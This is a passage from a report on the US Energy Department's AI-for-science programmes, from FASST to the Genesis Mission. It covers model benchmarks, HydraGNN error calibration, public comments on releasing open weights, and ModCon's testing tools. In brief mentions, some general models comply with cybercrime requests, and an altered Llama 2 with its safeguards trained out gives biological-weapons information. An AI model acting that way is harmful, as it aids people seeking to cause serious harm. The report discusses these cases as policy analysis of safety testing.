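There were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout answered only 31% of one set of basic science questions correctly, against 87% for SciGLM, but rose to 97% after being shown two worked examples, so its earlier errors probably came from the format rather than the science. On safety, the general models refused most requests about weapons but answered more questions about hazardous subjects correctly, and two of them complied with requests about cybercrime more often than most of the science models. FORGE-L lost less accuracy than Llama 4 Scout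 when the researchers altered the questions, but it scored near chance and so had little accuracy to lose.

The scores also need caution because they depend on the grading method. In chemistry, FORGE-L beat o4-mini by word overlap, and o4-mini came top only when GPT-4o did the grading. GPT-4o had also written the reference answers, and both GPT-4o and o4-mini come from OpenAI. Cappello and colleagues list a preference for self-generated answers among the known biases of model judges. Word overlap is a crude measure too, since it gives low scores to correct answers that use different words. The two automatic checks for fabrication differed even more, with one flagging 23% of Claude's chemistry answers and the other 91%. The logic and ethics results are more reliable because those questions had fixed answers.

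Herron and colleagues suggest that researchers may currently do better with the leading company models. Their evidence supports this for everyday questions and reasoning in text, and it counts against training a modest language model from scratch. Oak Ridge trained FORGE-L on its Frontier supercomputer with 257 billion tokens from more than 200 million articles, and the model still did poorly. Meta used about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, more than 150 times as many.

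The comparison doesn't show that training on scientific data is useless, because the science models were mostly older or much smaller than their rivals, and their developers had put less work into making them follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A fairer test would compare one model before and after scientific training. The study included Darwin 1.5, for instance, but not Meta's LLaMA-7B, the model it started from. The study also left out AuroraGPT, and companies have since replaced all three general models. The tests covered only text, while much of the case for FASST rested on simulation output and experimental data.

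### HydraGNN and its error estimates

HydraGNN is a neural network that treats a molecule or crystal as a graph, in which each atom is a node and lines connect neighbouring atoms. Each layer updates the numbers that describe an atom by combining them with its neighbours' numbers. After several layers, the network predicts the structure's total energy and the force on each atom. The training data come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow.

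In *Scalable Training of Trustworthy and Energy-Efficient Predictive Graph Foundation Models* (2024), Lupo Pasini, Choi and colleagues trained graph neural networks on 154 million atomic structures from five public datasets. They used up to 91% of the Frontier supercomputer to search for good network designs, then chose fifteen for an ensemble. Four were the most accurate, and the other eleven had used the least electricity within a slightly less accurate group. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the fifteen networks' outputs, and its stated uncertainty is their standard deviation.

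Accuracy varied widely between datasets. The last column of the table divides each dataset's average error by the standard deviation of its energies, which shows how large the error is compared with the differences the model has to predict.

| Dataset | Contents | Structures (millions) | Average energy error (eV per atom) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANI1x | Organic molecules | 5.0 | 0.0017 | 26% |
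| QM7-X | Small organic molecules | 4.2 | 0.014 | 8% |
| OC2020 | Catalyst surfaces | 134.9 | 0.022 | 8% |
| OC2022 | Oxide catalysts | 8.8 | 0.065 | 15% |
| MPTrj | Inorganic crystals | 1.6 | 0.248 | 36% |

The ensemble appears very accurate on ANI1x, but the energies in that dataset vary so little that even a tiny error matters. By both measures, its errors were largest on MPTrj, the smallest dataset.

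Lupo Pasini and colleagues define a trustworthy model as "simultaneously accurate and highly confident". This is odd, since a model should be confident only where it is accurate. Users need calibration, which *Graph Neural Network Interatomic Potential Ensembles with Calibrated Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2023) describes as agreement between the predicted uncertainty and the expected error. If errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of the true values should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. For example, if the ensemble's predicted uncertainty is 0.02 eV for each of 1,000 structures, about 680 of the true values should be within 0.02 eV of the predictions. If only 400 are, the predicted uncertainties are too small.

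The Oak Ridge team did not report such a count, although it had predictions and known answers for 20,480 test structures. It reported that the ensemble was very uncertain about some structures whose forces it predicted badly, and concluded that the models are "self-aware of their own regime of trustworthiness". This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many bad predictions had low uncertainty. The team also cautions that this measure of uncertainty may not reflect the actual quality of a prediction. The 2023 paper on similar networks shows how to remedy this by rescaling the uncertainties afterwards to fit the errors on data the networks were not trained on.

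Even perfect calibration would account only for the difference between HydraGNN's predictions and the results of the quantum calculations. Those calculations are themselves approximations, so validating a prediction about a real material would still require an experiment.

In a larger follow-up, *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data*, Lupo Pasini, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 467 million structures from 16 datasets covering more than 85 elements. The datasets are based on different approximations, so their energies are not directly comparable. The model therefore has a shared core and a separate output branch for each dataset, and a small additional network sets the weight of each branch according to chemical composition. The model has only 12 million parameters and screened 1.1 billion structures on Frontier in about 50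 seconds.

It also respects a law of physics that the 2024 design left to training. The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves:

force on atom i = −(gradient of the energy with respect to the position of atom i)

The older networks predicted energy and forces as separate outputs, so the two could be inconsistent. The new network calculates the forces from the energy. The team found that leaving low-weight branches out of the force calculation made it faster but introduced tiny errors in the forces. Because the forces would then no longer exactly match the predicted energy, the team kept all 16 branches for the large screening run.

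The results for the weighting network were less reassuring. When the researchers increased the number of atoms in a niobium–tantalum alloy but kept its proportions fixed, the branch given the most weight changed from one trained on inorganic materials to one trained on organic molecules. The test did not measure whether the predictions became worse, but there is no obvious reason to treat a metal like an organic molecule because the sample is bigger.

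HydraGNN's results on new tasks were mixed. After fine-tuning on 150 strained molecules, it had an average error of 0.68 eV, compared with 2.02 eV for the best adapted version of two rival families, UMA and MACE. But a HydraGNN network without pre-training reached 0.87 eV, so pre-training explains only a small part of that lead. On perovskites, a group of crystals, a MACE model was more than six times as accurate as HydraGNN. UMA, without any further training, predicted forces better than the fine-tuned HydraGNN on each of eight other systems, including water and metal oxides. Pre-training made HydraGNN worse on uracil, a small molecule. A laboratory would therefore have to test HydraGNN on each new kind of material before relying on it.

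### Company models inside the laboratories

Laboratory staff also use company models directly. Argonne has a gateway called Argo that passes their questions to OpenAI's models. Another Argonne service runs open-weight models on the laboratory's own computers and had handled more than 8.7 million requests by September 2025.

Laboratory staff see little of a closed model beyond its answers. OpenAI does not disclose its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, so Argonne had to write one for Argo. The same model may therefore behave differently in Argo and in ChatGPT.

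Staff can still estimate a closed model's uncertainty by asking the same question many times. They group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers scatter:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If ten runs all predict the same reaction product, H = 0. If five predict one product and five another, H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69. As with an ensemble, agreement does not prove that the answer is right.

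Cappello and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in chemistry, and also wrote the same molecule in different but equivalent notations. They measured how well the entropy separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.77 for predicting properties of molecules and from 0.86 to 0.99 for predicting reactions, but the models got most of the reactions wrong. Changing the notation generally made the predictions less accurate.

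An open-weight model also lets staff read the probability it assigns to each word and examine its internal activity, but they usually cannot see its training data. In the experiment on saving a model's state, the researchers had to assume from the paper's publication date that many of the models had not trained on that paper. With AuroraGPT, they could have checked by searching the training data.

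## What did outsiders advise, and what became of the plan?

On 12 September 2024, DOE published a request for information (RFI) inviting comments on FASST before it acted. DOE asked about data, computing, models, applications, workforce and governance. On models, it asked how to weigh the benefits of releasing scientific models openly against national security, and how to encourage energy-efficient models, perhaps with prizes. It also asked what should guide its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or cause harm), particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

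DOE did not ask how to validate a model or estimate its errors, perhaps because its laboratories had studied these problems for decades. A year later, the National Academies committee found that the laboratories' methods do not carry over to foundation models.

Comments were originally due on 11 November. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) reopened the period in December, citing "overwhelming public interest", and set a new deadline of 17 February 2025, four weeks after Donald Trump took office. DOE had not promised to publish the replies and does not appear to have released them or a summary. Some organisations posted their own, but no scientific society seems to have done so, which leaves the public record without a collective view from the physicists and chemists who would use the models.

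### Five replies

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software. Public Knowledge, which wrote *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024), is a public-interest group in Washington. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) represents nearly 400 companies. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) focused on safety. Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024), of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote mainly about pandemics in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security*.

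| Respondent | Open release | Safety testing | Public or private provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Open by default, ideally with the training data | Red-teaming with help from the open-source community | Public investment, with start-ups and non-profits as partners |
| Public Knowledge | Open weights, released in phases | Red-teaming and rigorous safety tests | Public infrastructure at every level |
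| SIIA | No position | No position on red-teaming | Science models with DOE's support, run partly on commercial clouds |
| Center for AI Policy | As much as the test results justify | Tests for accidents as well as misuse | Government and industry partners for testing |
| Hanke and colleagues | Open, except where a model could help cause a pandemic | Risk thresholds fixed before testing | Dangerous work in secured government facilities |

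Mozilla argued that open models are safer because more people look for their faults, that they suit universities and small firms that cannot afford the leading commercial products, and that they spread American technology abroad. It conceded that rapid spread is "a double edged sword". The best answer to Mozilla, in the Johns Hopkins reply, is that anyone can train the safeguards out of a model once its weights are public. Hanke and colleagues cite an altered version of Meta's Llama 2 that was significantly more likely than the original to provide information on biological weapons. When a volunteer finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maintainers can send out a corrected version, but DOE could not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

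Hanke and colleagues thought most biological data should stay open, except for certain data on pathogens that could start a pandemic, such as data on how they spread or evade immunity. They advised DOE to decide which outcomes to prevent, work out which abilities would make them possible, and then identify the data that would give a model those abilities. A battery model would raise no concern under this procedure, so the disagreement with Mozilla covers only a small part of what DOE meant to build.

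Public Knowledge hoped that releasing models in phases would reconcile openness with security. This works while a model is available only through DOE's own servers, but DOE cannot undo the last phase, when it publishes the weights. The Center for AI Policy proposed that test results determine which components DOE released and how closely it checked users' identities. Hanke and colleagues went further and asked DOE to set measurable thresholds in advance and attach a response to each, from identity checks to abandoning the model. Otherwise, DOE might be tempted to relax its standards for a model it had already paid for.

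Testing models for dangerous abilities is itself a problem. Hanke and colleagues opposed laboratory experiments on a model's ability to design pandemic pathogens. They suggested safe substitutes, such as checking whether the model's designs make a harmless microbe more transmissible. Someone would then have to extrapolate from the harmless microbe to the dangerous one, and validation is weakest for extrapolation. They also wanted DOE to keep detailed results secret, since these could serve as "misuse roadmaps". That is sensible, but it would prevent the outside scrutiny that Mozilla and Public Knowledge valued in open models.

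On who should provide the models, Public Knowledge argued that companies neglect research with little short-term profit, and that a government with its own experts could check models independently. The weak point is quality, because Oak Ridge later compared company models with its own language model and found the company models much better. SIIA agreed that the market had neglected models for science, but thought DOE could not reach the planned scale without commercial computing. It also noted that many leading models were available only in commercial clouds. However, a laboratory that rents a model loses it when the supplier withdraws it. SIIA recommended using several cloud companies with compatible systems, which makes it easier to change supplier but does not preserve a particular model. SIIA's members could also gain from the contracts.

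### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

FASST had no funding when these replies arrived. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing, wrote in November 2024 that he could not give a schedule for it for this reason. The Department of Energy AI Act, a bill before both houses of Congress, would have authorised the initiative, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Biden administration left office the same month, and FASST did not continue under the next one.

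Congress did fund AI models for science six months later, in Public Law 119-21, the large tax and spending law of July 2025. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the law gave DOE $150 million towards "self-improving" models, mainly for cleaning and preparing data, and gave the National Nuclear Security Administration $115 million for AI. Under Section 50404, DOE was to form a consortium with private partners, prepare the laboratories' data for AI, build the models and offer them to scientists through cloud services.

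In December, the Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) asked how to do this. DOE said it intended to post the non-confidential responses this time. The Federal Register notice again mentioned neither validation nor uncertainty. In one reply, *A Response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Foundation for American Innovation advised DOE to develop custom models with leading AI companies or specialised research organisations, arguing that general models had not been trained on enough niche scientific data, such as DNA sequences and experimental results.

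By then DOE had a new programme that the work could be part of. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, aiming to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order called for a platform that would use federal data to "train scientific foundation models" and create AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). It required the platform to meet federal rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, but committed no money.

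In December DOE announced $320 million for AI in science. It set aside $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) and selected Rick Stevens at Argonne to lead it. Another $40 million went to the American Science Cloud, which hosts models and data. Zhang notes that some of the awards came from funding calls DOE had opened in 2024. Lockwood adds that the total included $79 million for SciDAC, an older scientific computing programme, and argues that DOE was putting the Genesis label on existing spending.

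### ModCon's tests

ModCon has taken up the subject that DOE's notices left out. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), a set of slides from April, describes a shared testing system called the Proving Ground. Researchers register a model and a benchmark, which is made up of a task, data and a scoring method. The software runs the model, logs and scores its output, and flags unusual answers and broken constraints. Specialists can review the results, and a leaderboard will compare models on tasks that matter to the laboratories. Each benchmark also needs a reference solution and a full description of the software so that others can repeat the test.

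A separate safety team is building agents that inspect a model automatically. One agent reads the model's code, weights and documentation and compiles a dossier. Other agents then use the dossier to estimate the model's uncertainty, look for ways to attack and defend it, and explain how its outputs depend on its inputs. Scientists can run these checks on a laptop or every time they change the code, which should make testing routine. But a language model writes the dossier, so a mistake in it could cause errors in all the later checks.

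Teams building models seem to want such tools. When ModCon asked some of them what they needed most, seven named surrogates and five named adversarial evaluation. ModCon had also collected more than 330 "cards" that record what a model or agent can do, its limits and its intended use. The cards are a useful start because validation depends on knowing the intended use, but they don't show that anyone has validated the models.

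The plan for self-improving models is harder to reconcile with validation. ModCon's software, APEIRON, compares a model's predictions with new measurements and triggers further training when the two diverge. This suits particle accelerators, whose behavior changes over time. But the National Academies committee wanted laboratories to requalify a model for high-risk use after any change. If APEIRON retrains a controller every week, somebody has to repeat the validation each time or devise automatic tests good enough to replace it.

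DOE also no longer planned to build everything itself. Its fact sheet from the same month, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes agents built on the best reasoning models from American companies. These agents would plan research and run simulations, while specialised models trained on the laboratories' data would make predictions in physics, chemistry and biology.

### Genesis-Science-1 and the choice of open weights

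A company's closed model is awkward for a laboratory that needs to keep one version for years. In May 2026, Reflection AI, a start-up that specialises in open-weight models, agreed to provide models to the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). On 22 July DOE and another American company, Arcee AI, announced an open-weight model for science called Genesis-Science-1. The Department of Energy (2026) followed on 7 August with the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which invites companies and researchers to contribute models, data and tests.

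The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives practical reasons for the choice. Laboratories may need to run a model on their own computers, preserve a version, adapt it to a narrow field and avoid permanent dependence on a supplier. None of the five 2024 replies had emphasized preserving versions. The August announcement also cited open science and wider access, as Mozilla and Public Knowledge had.

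Arcee AI had a further reason for wanting an American model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek made many of the best open models, and Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) argues that institutions with sensitive work have to consider which country's laws govern a model's developer. A laboratory would still have to test an American model.

Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* describes how Arcee and DOE's scientists divide the work. Arcee finds the computing power, prepares the data and trains the model. The scientists supply material, choose realistic tasks, design the tests and judge the results. Arcee also conducts the evaluation, so it will be testing its own model, although the laboratories will have designed the tests.

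The training tasks imitate ordinary scientific computing. For example, the model may be given an old Fortran program, half-finished simulations and conflicting logs. It has to decide which results to trust, run further tests, recover when a tool fails and write a report. Experts then judge whether the conclusion is sound and whether another researcher could reproduce it. "Validate" therefore has a looser meaning here than in the weapons laboratories. The organisers have also asked for "held-out" tests, which they keep out of the training data.

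DOE's material must pass a release review before Arcee may train on it. Outside contributors first submit only a description. Reviewers assess it for scientific fit, rights and handling, the availability of experts and tests, and technical compatibility before a final selection. DOE gave the first contributors of training data until 28 August to deliver it, two weeks after applications closed. That leaves little time to check large scientific datasets for errors or sensitive content.

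The surrounding software will record the model's prompts, tool use, code changes, data, intermediate results and conclusions. Approved tools will run in isolated environments, and people will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources. These measures address two of Stevens's 2024 goals, reproducibility and justified conclusions. But a complete record of a calculation does not show how far off the answer may be. The controls also apply only where an institution uses them, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the surrounding software.

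That makes releasing the weights the most important safety decision in the project. When DOE and Arcee announced the model, they did not name a test result that would stop the release, although Hanke and colleagues had asked for such thresholds. The main subjects so far are simulation, old computer code, materials and energy, where the danger is probably smaller than in virology, but the wider initiative also covers biology.

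Arcee described a model of about a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as large as AuroraGPT-7B-2T, and planned to release it in 2026 with a technical report and public demonstrations. Arcee did not list the training data among the things it would release, so Mozilla would get only part of what it wanted. Arcee does not appear to have released the model by early December 2026.

### The position in late 2026

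In November, FASST's old web address led to a page on "Super Intelligence", DOE's new term for AI. Under "Responsible SI", DOE lists safety work that includes adversarial testing of AI models against cyber threats to the power grid, and secure testbeds where developers can try new tools and hardware. The heading no longer includes the word "trustworthy", but much of the red-teaming that FASST promised remains.

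Genesis has grown quickly. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* reports that in July DOE chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Further awards in October brought the first-year total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Twelve of the October awards share $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. One will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training models, and another will develop a shared AI system for designing and running particle accelerators. Companies and other partners have promised more than $800 million in support, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Some of this is computing credits and access to models rather than cash.

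Critics say that other research is paying for the programme. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* traces most of the initial funding to DOE's regular budget. DOE's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview* makes Genesis a main priority while proposing to cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or about 13%. The American Institute of Physics reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, called this kind of arrangement a "Genesis tax" on the rest of DOE's research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that Genesis takes nothing away because its tools serve every field. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, also rejected reports of diverted funds in an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

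Wright's reply does not fully answer the objection, since a tool that helps every field still uses money that could have paid for something else. But Lockwood's criticism partly weakens Foster's, because scientists keep their funding if DOE has merely relabelled an existing project. The charge of diversion is more serious where Genesis pays for new work out of a shrinking budget, and the public totals do not separate new work from relabelled projects. A House committee supported Genesis in June but asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

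All this is hard to compare with Stevens's targets of three domain models, ten applications and 1,000 active users for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. ModCon's April slides list 14 model teams, in fields such as fusion, biology and the power grid, so Genesis covers many of the areas he outlined. But the number of teams doesn't show how many models are finished, and the 330 cards include models from outside DOE. ModCon's $30 million would come to $15,000 for each of the about 2,000 staff Stevens expected the work to need. An outside company, rather than DOE, is training the largest open model, and DOE contributes data, tests and expert judgement.

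Gil told Congress in December 2025 that he would judge Genesis by its computing capacity, the size and readiness of its datasets, its models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists use the models. Genesis could do well on all four measures even if its models give error estimates that are far too small.
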